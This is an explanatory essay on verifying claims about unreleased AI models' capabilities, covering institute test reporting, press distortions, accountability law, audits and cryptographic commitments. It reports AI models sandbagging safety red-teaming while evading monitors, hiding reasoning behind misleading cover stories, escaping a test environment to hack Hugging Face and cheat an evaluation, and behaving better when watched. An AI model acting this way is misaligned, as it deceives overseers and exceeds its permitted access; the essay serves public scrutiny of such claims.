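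A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that OpenAI found the model had quietly underperformed on some internal safety research tasks, including red-teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. Deliberate underperformance can't explain a success on Zero Energy, because a model needs either the ability or a way to cheat to break into a network.

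### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

One genuine success shows that a model can do something under the conditions of the test. A failure might mean that the model can't do it, or that it reached its spending limit, had poor tools, refused, deliberately underperformed or was unlucky. Even ten failures could be bad luck, since a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten runs about 35% of the time.

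GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but AISI noted that it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Reporting only the failures would have encouraged people to assume that the model was safe to use without extra precautions.

Such an assumption would have been wrong for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular concluded that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but AISI then found that it took over a hardened network in every completed run. The two findings are compatible because Irregular and AISI used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened", and AISI's setup error made its network easier to attack. Still, Irregular's finding did not prove that hardened networks were safe.

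If an institute announces that it found no evidence that Model X can take over a corporate network, how much that reassures us should depend mainly on how hard the institute tried to get the model to do it. The result would be fairly reassuring if experts had spent two months working with a version that had its safeguards turned off, but not if the institute had only run automated tests for three days.

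### The least a confirmation should state

A useful confirmation can fit on one page. Besides the model's name and the result, it should give:

- the version tested, the dates, and whether the developer's claim is about the same version
- which safeguards were off
- the model's tools and internet access, and any limits on time, tokens or money
- what access the model started with, what defenses it faced, and any mistakes in the setup
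- how many runs the testers started, how many finished and how many succeeded
- who ran the test, and whether the developer had seen the tasks beforehand
- how the testers checked for cheating, and any signs that the model suspected a test or held back
- the most likely wrong conclusion, such as that the model could beat a network with active defenders

None of this explains how the model broke in, so it would give an attacker little help. A developer is most likely to object to naming the checkpoint, especially if it is still secret. The institute could then leave out the name and state only whether the checkpoint it tested matches the one in the developer's claim.

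## How claims about unreleased models spread and how to check them

Most people learn about a test of an unreleased model from a headline, a post on X, or an article based on another article, rather than from the tester's own report. Many of these retellings are accurate, but others leave out the test conditions or who made the claim, and a few contradict the original report.

### From AISI's page to the headlines

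AISI's April report on Claude Mythos Preview is public, so anyone can check later accounts against it. AISI had the model attack simulated networks by itself and measured how far it got. AI Productivity's *AISI Tests Claude Mythos Preview for Offensive Cyber Capabilities* said the evaluation was about "uplift" to human attackers. Measuring uplift would have required a different study, with human participants, because a model can be a strong attacker on its own and still be little help to a beginner.

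Smith's AI-generated article on the site gentic.news, *Claude Mythos Scores 73% on Expert CTF, Completes Full 32-Step Network Attack*, was more accurate. It gave the right scores and mentioned that nobody was defending the networks. Its change from AISI's "step up" over earlier models to "significant leap" was minor, since AISI itself had called the improvement on network attacks significant. The bigger problem is that the site marked the story "Corroborated", citing the news site The Decoder and the forum LessWrong. Both probably got their numbers from AISI. If so, they confirm only that AISI published those numbers, and any mistake in AISI's test would have appeared in all three places.

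In May, AISI reported on the model's newer checkpoint. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quoted the success rates in full. The Decoder's headline, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, gave the same news without the failures. "All" meant two simulations, and the model had failed seven of its ten attempts at the second. The headline was true, but someone who read nothing else could easily think the model never failed.

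Companies' claims can lose their attribution in the same way. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in real software. AISI's published tests didn't cover this. Value the Markets' *Recent Changes to AI Model Oversight*, written for investors, said the model had "demonstrated an extraordinary ability" to find such flaws. Investors couldn't tell from that sentence that the evidence came mainly from the company selling the model.

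Leaks are retold even more times. In June 2026, The Information reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) credited The Information and described a request. Two days later the story reached a Ukrainian technology site, probably through TechCrunch, which the article links to several times. *Білий дім просить OpenAI уповільнити випуск нової моделі через проблеми безпеки* (Сизов, 2026) describes a request in its headline but an order in its first paragraph. If it was a request, OpenAI chose to agree and another company could refuse. An order would have needed some legal authority, which a reporter would want to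 identify.

### "Completed" became "published"

On May 5, NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Tom's Hardware correctly reported the figure as a count of completed assessments and attributed it to the Commerce Department.

Descriptions of the number changed in June, after The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* said the center "had already published more than 40 model evaluations", which gave everyone a shared baseline. Value the Markets wrote that CAISI had evaluated "over 40 AI models" and built a "public repository of knowledge". This repeats the mistake of treating the evaluations as published and adds a second by counting evaluations as models, when CAISI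 may have evaluated the same model several times.

Nothing in NIST's announcement supports the word "published". CAISI also probably couldn't have published all 40, since some were on unreleased models, none of which NIST had named. Other sources from the time describe a much smaller public output. Axios's story about the May announcement mentioned one published evaluation, of China's DeepSeek. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the center's public work comparing Chinese models with American ones but didn't mention a library of reports on American models.

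When officials stop an agency from publishing its evaluations, it is easy to assume, mistakenly, that the 40 it has done were published. The Standing did list NIST among its sources, but labeled it "secondary" and the Journal "primary". The Journal was the right source for the halt, which it had reported first, but NIST was the first source for the number of evaluations.

This error affects how people judge the halt. Someone who believes that 40 reports were public might look for them on NIST's website, find only a few, and conclude that the government had deleted the rest. The error also makes CAISI look far more open before June than it was. The center had never published most of its work, and the halt stopped it from publishing more.

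### What Executive Order 14409 requires

The order is three pages long in the Federal Register, so checking a claim about it takes a few minutes. Under its "voluntary framework", developers "would be able to" give the government access to their models, and section 3(c) rules out using the framework to create a mandatory license. The order places many requirements on federal agencies but doesn't oblige developers to submit anything.

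McNeal correctly described this as a call for companies to submit models voluntarily, and CBS News also called the August framework voluntary. Сизов wrote that the order "obliges" certain companies to provide their models "voluntarily", which is a contradiction. A reader who remembered only "obliges" would think the United States had made government review compulsory.

Value the Markets made a different mistake, writing that the order "transfers oversight authority from CAISI" to a classified system. The order doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the classified cyber tests to other agencies and has them consult the commerce secretary through the head of NIST. CAISI had no authority over companies to transfer, because its testing was voluntary too. According to the Journal, officials separately told CAISI to stop publishing, an instruction that isn't in the order.

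"Voluntary" can also mislead readers into thinking that companies feel free to refuse. If Altman's reported remark was accurate, the government was choosing GPT-5.6's first customers within a month of the order. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users from two models. The order does not mandate review, so a fair summary would be that companies take part voluntarily but the administration has pressed them to cooperate.

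### The Axios report on employees' fears

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, reported that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released. Mills cited more than two dozen unnamed people "familiar with the internal debates", who said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the companies can fix this, while others want them to stop training new models.

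OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work. In their replies, neither company denied the report or confirmed what any model had done. Companies often avoid discussing unannounced products whether or not a story is true.

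The story became stronger as it spread, beginning with Axios's own headline, "AI employees sound alarm: models too powerful to ever release", although the article included insiders who thought the problem was fixable. About six hours later, the celebrity news site TMZ published *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026), which repeated the "ever" and left out both companies' replies. Where Mills had written that models were showing less of their work, TMZ wrote that it was "impossible to know what the A.I. is thinking". It also concluded that "industry leaders are seriously concerned", although its previous paragraph reported that employees thought some top executives were out of touch with the risks.

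Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) followed the Axios story more closely in its text than in its headline, and collected reactions from X. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, called the alarm "nearly universal". He may have meant alarm about AI in general, but next to the Axios story the phrase suggests that nearly everyone at the two companies agrees. Mills wrote "many", and said that some of the people describing the debate were outside the companies. Two dozen sources can't show what share of thousands of employees holds a view.

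Outsiders can check some parts of the Axios report better than others.

| Claim | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| The companies have much stronger models than their public ones | Partly. Anyone can study the mathematical proofs these models have produced and give the same problems to public models |
| The models are hard to contain | Very little. An escape that affects another organization leaves evidence outside the company |
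| The models hide their reasoning | Nothing, without transcripts of what the models wrote and did |
| Many employees think the strongest models are unsafe to release | Nothing yet. A staff survey or testimony from named employees would help |
| The companies are debating whether to keep future models internal | Only the eventual decisions |

OpenAI disclosed earlier in 2026 that two of its models, which were unreleased according to Mills, had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The escape left evidence on Hugging Face's systems, which the company could examine itself, so the public didn't have to depend entirely on OpenAI's account. The incident makes the claim about containment more believable, but doesn't show that today's internal models behave the same way.

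OpenAI's decisions also fit the report. In September it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because researchers had raised safety concerns. The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026) compared how 15 outlets covered the cancellation and concluded that they agreed on the facts but framed them differently. The comparison was automated, so it is weak evidence about the press. The article's own headline also frames the event, since "didn't quite meet its own bar" sounds much milder than "safety concerns".

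Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and they are probably right that a serious debate is going on, since they are in a good position to know. The report is much weaker evidence of what the models can do. The claim about containment omits the model's name, a description of the test and the number of attempts, so even an institute that had tested every model at both companies couldn't tell which result to confirm. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Their testimony would help most if it included those missing details.

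### Claims that outsiders can check without the model

The mathematical evidence is different because readers can check the work itself. As Mills reports, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. A mathematician who has never used either model can check a proof for mistakes, and if there are none, the theorem is true regardless of what the company gains by announcing it.

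A computer can do much of this checking. In a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes every step in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. OpenAI published Lean versions of some of its autumn 2026 proofs, and anyone can run the checker on them at home. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem the company says it proved, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

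Experts can check whether a proof is correct, but a correct proof shows less about the model that produced it. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental, unreleased model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. That was enough for a gold medal. OpenAI published the solutions, which three former medalists had graded for the company, and anyone with the right training could confirm that they were correct. But people had already solved the problems, and solutions were circulating online by the time of the announcement. Readers had to trust OpenAI that the model had solved them by itself, within the contest's time limits and without the internet.

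The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence because nobody had a proof to copy. It doesn't show how much the mathematician contributed, how many attempts failed or what they cost, all of which someone deciding whether to pay for the model would want to know. But it is enough to show that people using the model can produce mathematics that nobody had managed before.

Claims that a model can hack are usually harder to check. When a model takes over a simulated network, the main evidence is a log of what it did, which the company could have edited. Outsiders can't repeat the attack without the model, and they usually don't have the network either. Publishing every step might also help criminals.

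The closest thing to proof of a claim about an unreleased model is a flaw it found in real software. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaw, outsiders can install the old version and check whether it was there. They can also test whether other models find it. Newport reports in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that researchers tried this after Anthropic's announcement, and all eight existing models they tested found the same flaw. The security researcher Bruce Schneier similarly concluded, "You don't need Mythos to find the vulnerabilities they found."

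This was a useful check on Anthropic's publicity, but it didn't measure what Mythos could do. The result depends heavily on how much help the older models got, because it is far easier to spot a flaw in a page of code that someone has already picked out than to find it in an entire operating system. An attacker must also work out how to exploit the flaw, for example by finding an input that corrupts the computer's memory in just the right way. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview improved most clearly at exploiting flaws, and having eight models find a known flaw doesn't test that skill.

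Biological claims are even harder to check. The most convincing evidence that a model can design a dangerous pathogen would be a design that works, but publishing it could cause the harm everyone is trying to prevent, and checking it would take a specialized laboratory. For these claims and most serious hacking claims, the public needs a tester it trusts. An impressive mathematical proof doesn't remove that need, because a model that is brilliant at mathematics might still be mediocre at evading a company's defenders.

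### Claims that an institute tested a model

A company or an anonymous account could claim that AISI or CAISI had tested a secret model, or had approved it. There seems to be no well-documented case of an institute publicly correcting a viral claim like this. False claims are still a risk because the institutes often won't confirm or deny what they have tested, and even true official statements can be confusing.

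In September 2026, the technology site ITPro asked the British government why AISI hadn't tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes the Cabinet Office's answer that AISI worked closely with companies including Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Both parts of the answer may be true, but the model it said AISI had tested wasn't the one ITPro had asked about. If someone shortened the answer for a social media post, readers could easily think that AISI had tested Anthropic's newest model.

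People can also dismiss a real test as fake. Daily News' *Fictional Tweet Claims UK AISI Evaluated Next-Gen AI Models* summarizes a post about AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and calls it fictional, partly because the models supposedly don't exist. Both models existed, and AISI had published a report on them. The summary sounds like careful fact-checking, but a language model with out-of-date training data probably wrote it. Checking AISI's website would have prevented the mistake.

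### How to check a claim

1. Find the first source, and count origins instead of outlets. Dozens of articles about the halt at CAISI may depend on the same few officials who spoke to the Journal. Gizmodo told its readers that the Journal was "citing unnamed sources", while The Standing's headline presented the order as fact.

2. Identify the model and the version. ITPro wrote that AISI had access to "Claude Mythos 5" in April, but the model it tested that month was Mythos Preview. With names this similar, a result can easily end up attached to the wrong model. If the tester used an earlier checkpoint, even the right name may not be enough.

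3. Separate "tested" from "confirmed". The Cabinet Office said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, but it didn't say what AISI had found. A company could truthfully announce that an institute had tested its model even if the result was terrible.

4. Compare the verbs with those in the original. The headline of Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, is about something that might happen. The summary on the same page states that AISI "won't be granted access". The White House had reportedly asked only for a delay, which left room for AISI to test the models later.

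5. Look for the evaluator's own page. It often answers the most important question in its first paragraph. In the abstract of its report on the two Astra models, for example, AISI warns that it tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled. If there is no such page, the claim might still be true, but the institute hasn't publicly confirmed it there.

6. Read "no comment" as no evidence either way. An institute may give the same answer about every unannounced model, including those it has never seen.

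7. Ask what could be checked without the model. For a theorem, that may be everything that matters. For a software flaw, it may be possible only after the maintainers have fixed it. For a simulated attack, ask who ran the test and whether they had a stake in the result.

A careful writer might summarize the Axios report like this: "More than two dozen unnamed people told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic have internal models that are hard to control, and that many employees think these can't be safely released. The companies didn't deny it. It isn't clear which models they meant or how anyone tested them." This is less exciting than "too powerful to ever release", but readers can see from it what they still need to find out.

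## Accountability and proposed rules for publication

A reader who works out that a claim about an unreleased model is false can't make anyone withdraw it. Regulators and courts sometimes can, but most of the laws they use punish companies for what they say. Those laws are much less useful against a company that says nothing, and hardly any of them apply to a government AI institute.

### When a developer misleads customers or investors

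Suppose a developer announces that its unreleased model can take over almost any corporate network, but its own records show one success in 50 attempts. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims that would matter to customers. A company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the FTC could demand the test records and wouldn't have to run the model itself.

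In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general text. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support, but paid no fine. A claim about a model that nobody can buy would be harder to act against, because the FTC would probably have to show that it could influence purchases of something else, such as the company's other models. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the White House's AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), which negotiates voluntary commitments with the companies the FTC would be investigating.

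Investors have better protection because American securities law forbids false statements about anything important to someone buying or selling a company's shares. The law covers private companies raising money as well as listed ones. In April 2025, prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with raising more than $40 million by falsely claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that human contractors had done the work.

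A developer takes less legal risk by hiding a bad result than by inventing a good one. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company's silence breaks the SEC's rule against misleading statements only if it makes something else the company said misleading. A developer that never mentions its model's hacking ability is probably safe under that rule, but one that tells investors its models pose no serious cyber risk may not be. The law is stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. The company must then disclose its main risks, which could well include a model that keeps escaping its test environment, and investors can sue over what it leaves out.

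Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, including by omission. But this power too concerns products that consumers might buy. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk fits unreleased models better, though its penalties are small.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Regulators rarely know what is in a developer's test records unless an employee tells them. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, and it bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had done that. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The SEC's program offers little to an employee who knows about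 a dangerous model but doesn't know of any investors who were deceived. That employee has to look to state laws such as California's.

Testers at CAISI are covered instead by the federal law that protects government employees who reveal what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can go to the press only if the information is unclassified and no statute specifically forbids its release, but they can take even classified information to an inspector general. British law also protects civil servants who report wrongdoing, except when the disclosure is itself a crime, as it may be under the Official Secrets Act. In both countries, a tester can report to another official fairly safely but takes a risk by going public.

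### Correcting an institute

If CAISI publishes a wrong score, the developer can ask for a correction. The Information Quality Act of 2000 requires federal agencies to have a procedure for this, and NIST has one. Courts have generally refused to review the outcome, so the agency is mostly judging its own mistake. The act covers only information an agency has published, so nobody can use it to challenge a decision not to publish.

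If the government stays silent, a congressional committee can subpoena documents and officials. Budd, Khanna and the five senators who wrote to the administration in the summer of 2026 could only request information. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, but the president could still claim executive privilege, and a committee would normally hear classified results in closed session.

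The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say as part of their legislative work. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. A member could do the same with a test result, although their colleagues could discipline them and developers might stop sharing models. British Members of Parliament have a similar privilege. But civil servants who appear before a parliamentary committee speak on behalf of ministers, so AISI's director couldn't easily use a hearing to publish information a minister wanted to withhold.

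The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that only Congress could create and fund an independent testing authority. It also notes that government testers and developers may disagree about how serious a problem is, and that nobody knows what happens if they still disagree after the 30-day review. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls for hearings, mandatory disclosure whenever the government restricts a model, and a right to challenge the restriction in court.

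An obligation to publish also needs a penalty for ignoring it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that an agency that fails to report on its reviews should have to notify an inspector general or Congress. If it kept failing, its authority to review models would expire unless Congress renewed it. This would give officials a reason to publish that they currently lack. They wouldn't necessarily publish test results, since De Mooy mainly wants statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the government decided.

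### Will the outside auditors publish their findings?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The commitments they have announced do not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

The promise comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. Under the two-page document, the auditor assesses whether a company's internal controls are working and reports to an independent committee of its board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to give "the American people and our customers confidence" in the technology (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*). A report that only directors read seems unlikely to give them that confidence.

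The companies agreed at a December 3 meeting with the White House to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls a month later, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by January 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the year-end deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the audit is never completed.

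Even a published audit might not confirm what a model can do. An auditor could report that a company's alarms reliably detect a model breaking into outside systems, but not say how good the model is at breaking in.

The accord also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it sets no qualifications or rules for handling conflicts of interest, so a firm might audit controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the complaint is fair. American law bars a listed company's financial auditor from selling it many kinds of consulting, and the auditor's opinion is public.

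In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something closer to public confirmation, in which outside evaluators would work inside the company with a right to publish and access similar to that of its own risk teams. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding that was merely unfavorable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, said that a company that starts by reserving a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, since some details would help attackers. But Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. A company that decides for itself what is proprietary will often be tempted to hide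 unfavorable findings, so someone outside the company should settle disputes.

Edwards and Chiodo also worry that evaluators who are given desks and invited to staff drinks will befriend the staff and become reluctant to criticize them. Models may also respond differently to these evaluators. Krywko describes experiments by the nonprofit lab Transluce in which models gave more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to AI company employees. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator using a staff account might see slightly better behavior than the public would.

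### Arguments for and against secrecy

Most of the good reasons officials and developers give for secrecy justify withholding certain details or delaying publication, but not withholding a result forever.

Even a result published without details can help an attacker. A foreign intelligence service can learn from it which company's model is worth stealing, and rival developers can learn that a capability is possible, which may save them much of the work of achieving it. Ordinary criminals gain less because they can't run an unreleased model. The result would be more useful to them after the launch, when secrecy about the model has usually ended anyway.

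Trade secrets are a much weaker reason to withhold test results once a developer has announced its model. Companies then tend to publish their impressive scores themselves, and the scores they leave out are not trade secrets just because they may be embarrassing.

Losing voluntary access is a more serious danger for AISI and CAISI. An institute that never publishes may do private work worth more than any public report, but it can't also check companies' claims for the public. The conflict between keeping access and publishing would be smaller if every developer accepted the same publication terms, because none would gain by choosing a more discreet institute, and a company that refused would stand out.

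Publication can also spoil tests. Developers can train models on tasks they have seen, and models can learn what a test looks like from published reports. Institutes often publish scores and keep the tasks private, but they still have to replace tasks as details leak. That costs money, and CAISI is short of funds.

The most urgent argument for publication is public safety. Hospitals need to know if a model can break into their computer systems. Officials can warn them privately, but those warnings reach only the organizations officials think to include. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, but De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organizations had early access to frontier models under the government's process.

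Selective access is also unfair to competitors. A bank that gets a model early can repair its systems before its rivals know there is a problem. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access and refusing the other, or holding back a model to help a company in which the president's family has invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect them if the rules were secret. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the largest developers may like such an arrangement because they help write the rules and smaller companies don't.

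Publishing can also distort the market. When a government institute announces that a model is better at hacking than any other it has tested, the developer gets publicity it couldn't buy. The institute should therefore publish weak results on the same terms as strong ones.

Publication also lets other scientists find mistakes, but only if they know how the institute ran the test, which is the information security officials most want to withhold. A two-line statement that a model took over a network gives scientists almost nothing to check. Scientific review is therefore mainly a reason to publish a full report later, while safety is a reason to publish a short statement now.

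Supporters of publication also expect it to build trust, but it may not if people suspect that politicians edited the report. The Brennan Center points out that some AI developers have given large sums to the president or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. A favorable report on one of their models would be more convincing if officials had no power to change it.

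### Drug applications and bank stress tests

American drug regulators face a similar problem with products that aren't on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't reveal that a new drug application exists until it approves the drug, unless the application's existence is already public. If it is, the FDA still keeps the data confidential, but its commissioner may release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data when the public needs it to consider a particular issue, for example before an open meeting of expert advisers. The FDA makes much more information available after approval.

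An AI institute could follow the same steps by saying nothing about an unannounced model, publishing a summary once the developer announces it, and publishing a fuller report at launch. The comparison with drugs fails for models that never launch, because a company's own staff may use an unreleased model every day, while few patients outside trials take an unapproved drug.

The FDA's experience also shows that companies can omit serious findings when a regulator lets them describe its conclusions. For many years, the agency didn't publish most of the letters in which it declined to approve a drug. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the agency compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The releases contained only 14% of the points in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the matching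 releases mentioned it. In September 2025, the FDA announced that it would start publishing new letters promptly after sending them. System cards that summarize an institute's findings deserve the same suspicion as those press releases.

Bank supervisors keep more information secret. Their examination reports and ratings are confidential, and a bank may not reveal even its own rating. This is because supervisors want banks to be frank with them and worry that bad news could start a run. But the Federal Reserve must test the largest banks against a hypothetical recession and publish a summary of the results that names each bank and shows how much capital it would have left.

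US regulators first published stress test results for individual banks in May 2009, during the financial crisis. Of the 19 large banks tested, ten needed to raise about $75 billion in total. Markets reacted fairly calmly, although the announcement could have caused a panic, and nearly all of the ten banks raised the money from private investors. Other rescue measures also contributed to this outcome, so it was not due to publication alone.

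The confidential part of bank supervision has a worse record. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned this from the Federal Reserve's own review the following month, too late for depositors to act on it. Earlier publication might have forced the bank to fix its problems, or might have started the run sooner.

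Journalists can read meaning into a refusal to comment by AISI or CAISI, and an approach modeled on stress tests could solve this problem. Suppose an institute tested the most capable model at every large developer each spring, including internal models, and published the results on a fixed day in June. It could name the company but not the model: "The best model at Company A took over the network in eight of ten runs." Every company would appear every year, so nobody could infer anything from who was on the list. Competitors would learn roughly how far ahead Company A was, but not what it planned to sell or when.

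The Federal Reserve has also had to worry that disclosure could spoil its tests. For years it withheld many details of the models it uses to calculate losses, partly so that banks couldn't arrange their business to pass. Banks objected that they couldn't challenge calculations they couldn't see, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models.

Neither system would be easy to copy without new laws. A drug company can't sell its product without the FDA's approval, and a bank can't decline an examination, but an AI developer that dislikes an institute's publication rules can refuse to share its model.

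### Rules an institute could adopt now

An institute with no legal powers can still ask for better terms before it starts testing. It is in its strongest position then, because the developer wants the test and neither side knows the result. A useful publication clause would cover a few points that existing agreements often leave to goodwill:

- The institute may publish the model's name, the version, the result and the test conditions once the developer has announced the model.
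- The developer has 14 days to request redactions, and only for security or trade secrets.
- A person whom both sides chose in advance settles disputes.
- The published report states how many redactions it contains and the reason for each.
- The same terms apply whether the model succeeds or fails.

Some developers would refuse. An institute might then reasonably accept a confidential test, but it should tell the public that it sometimes does so.

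A fixed delay would help with models that a developer never announces. Security researchers have used such deadlines for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In July 2025, the team also began naming the company and the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw.

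A 90-day delay before publication is long for AI. If AISI had waited 90 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, it would have published on July 6, when Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos 5. A better rule might be to publish a short statement when the developer announces the model and the full report 90 days later. For a model that stays secret, the institute could publish a result without naming the model or its developer six months after testing, unless a senior official gave written reasons for waiting longer. The developer might still object that people would guess whose model it was.

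A short statement could give the severity of a result without the method. The White House did something like this in December, when it repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as The Jerusalem Post reports. That could be true even if the discoveries pose a serious threat to a few people next year. An institute would need a scale it had publicly defined beforehand. De Mooy notes that export rules have long worked this way, combining classified assessment methods with public thresholds for things like encryption key length. On a scale for hacking, level three might mean that the model took over an undefended network in at least half of its runs, and level four that it did the same against human defenders. A level alone would leave out a lot, so the institute should also publish the main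 test conditions.

The institute also needs a right to correct misstatements about its work, as the UK Statistics Authority does for official statistics. In September 2017, the authority's head told Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, in a public letter that his claim about regaining £350 million a week after leaving the European Union was "a clear misuse of official statistics". Johnson still defended the figure, but newspapers could report that the authority had rejected it.

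For unreleased models, this right should cover only false statements that developers themselves make about the institute's tests. Correcting other rumors would bring back the problem with occasional denials, because an investor who read that AISI had found a secret model "alarmingly powerful" could wait a week for a correction and take silence as confirmation. Under the narrower rule, AISI's silence can reveal nothing that the developer hasn't already disclosed. AISI would have to correct every such statement quickly, because a missed correction would look like an endorsement.

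### A cryptographic commitment

An institute that can't publish a result yet can publish a hash of its report now and use it later to prove that the report hasn't changed. Anthropic used hashes this way for some of the software flaws that Mythos Preview found.

Suppose AISI finishes a report on March 10 which finds that Model X took over a network in three of ten runs. Call the report m. AISI picks a long random number, r, and puts it in front of the report. It then calculates

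C = SHA-256(r ‖ m)

where ‖ means joining the two together and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Whatever the length of the report, C has 64 characters. AISI publishes C with the date and keeps r and m secret. In June, after the developer has announced the model, AISI publishes both. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and if the answer is C, the report is the same one AISI had in March.

The random number r prevents anyone from guessing the report from its hash. A one-line report in a standard form, such as "Model X succeeded in 3 of 10 runs", would have only 11 possible versions, one for each number of successes from 0 to 10. Without r, a journalist could hash all 11 and see which one matched. If r is 256 bits long, each version has about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, which is too many for anyone to try.

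AISI can't cheat by preparing a second report with the same hash. With the best known methods, finding two inputs with the same hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 11 trillion years for a computer making a billion billion attempts per second. Because AI companies are making discoveries in cryptography so quickly, a cautious institute might publish a second hash from a different function, such as SHA-3, so that a forger would have to break both functions.

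An easier way to cheat is to write two reports, one in which the model succeeds and one in which it fails, publish both hashes and later reveal whichever report is convenient. The institute can rule this out by numbering its hashes and promising to reveal the document behind each one. Journalists might also infer from a new hash that a test had just finished. To avoid this, the institute could publish a hash every Monday, using a page that reads "no report this week" when it had nothing to report.

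The institute could also hash the report in parts, each with its own random number. At the announcement, it might publish the parts that give the result and the test conditions, and withhold the method until the danger had passed. One part could contain a hash of the model's files. If the developer later claimed to have released the same version, an auditor with access to those files could check the claim against that hash.

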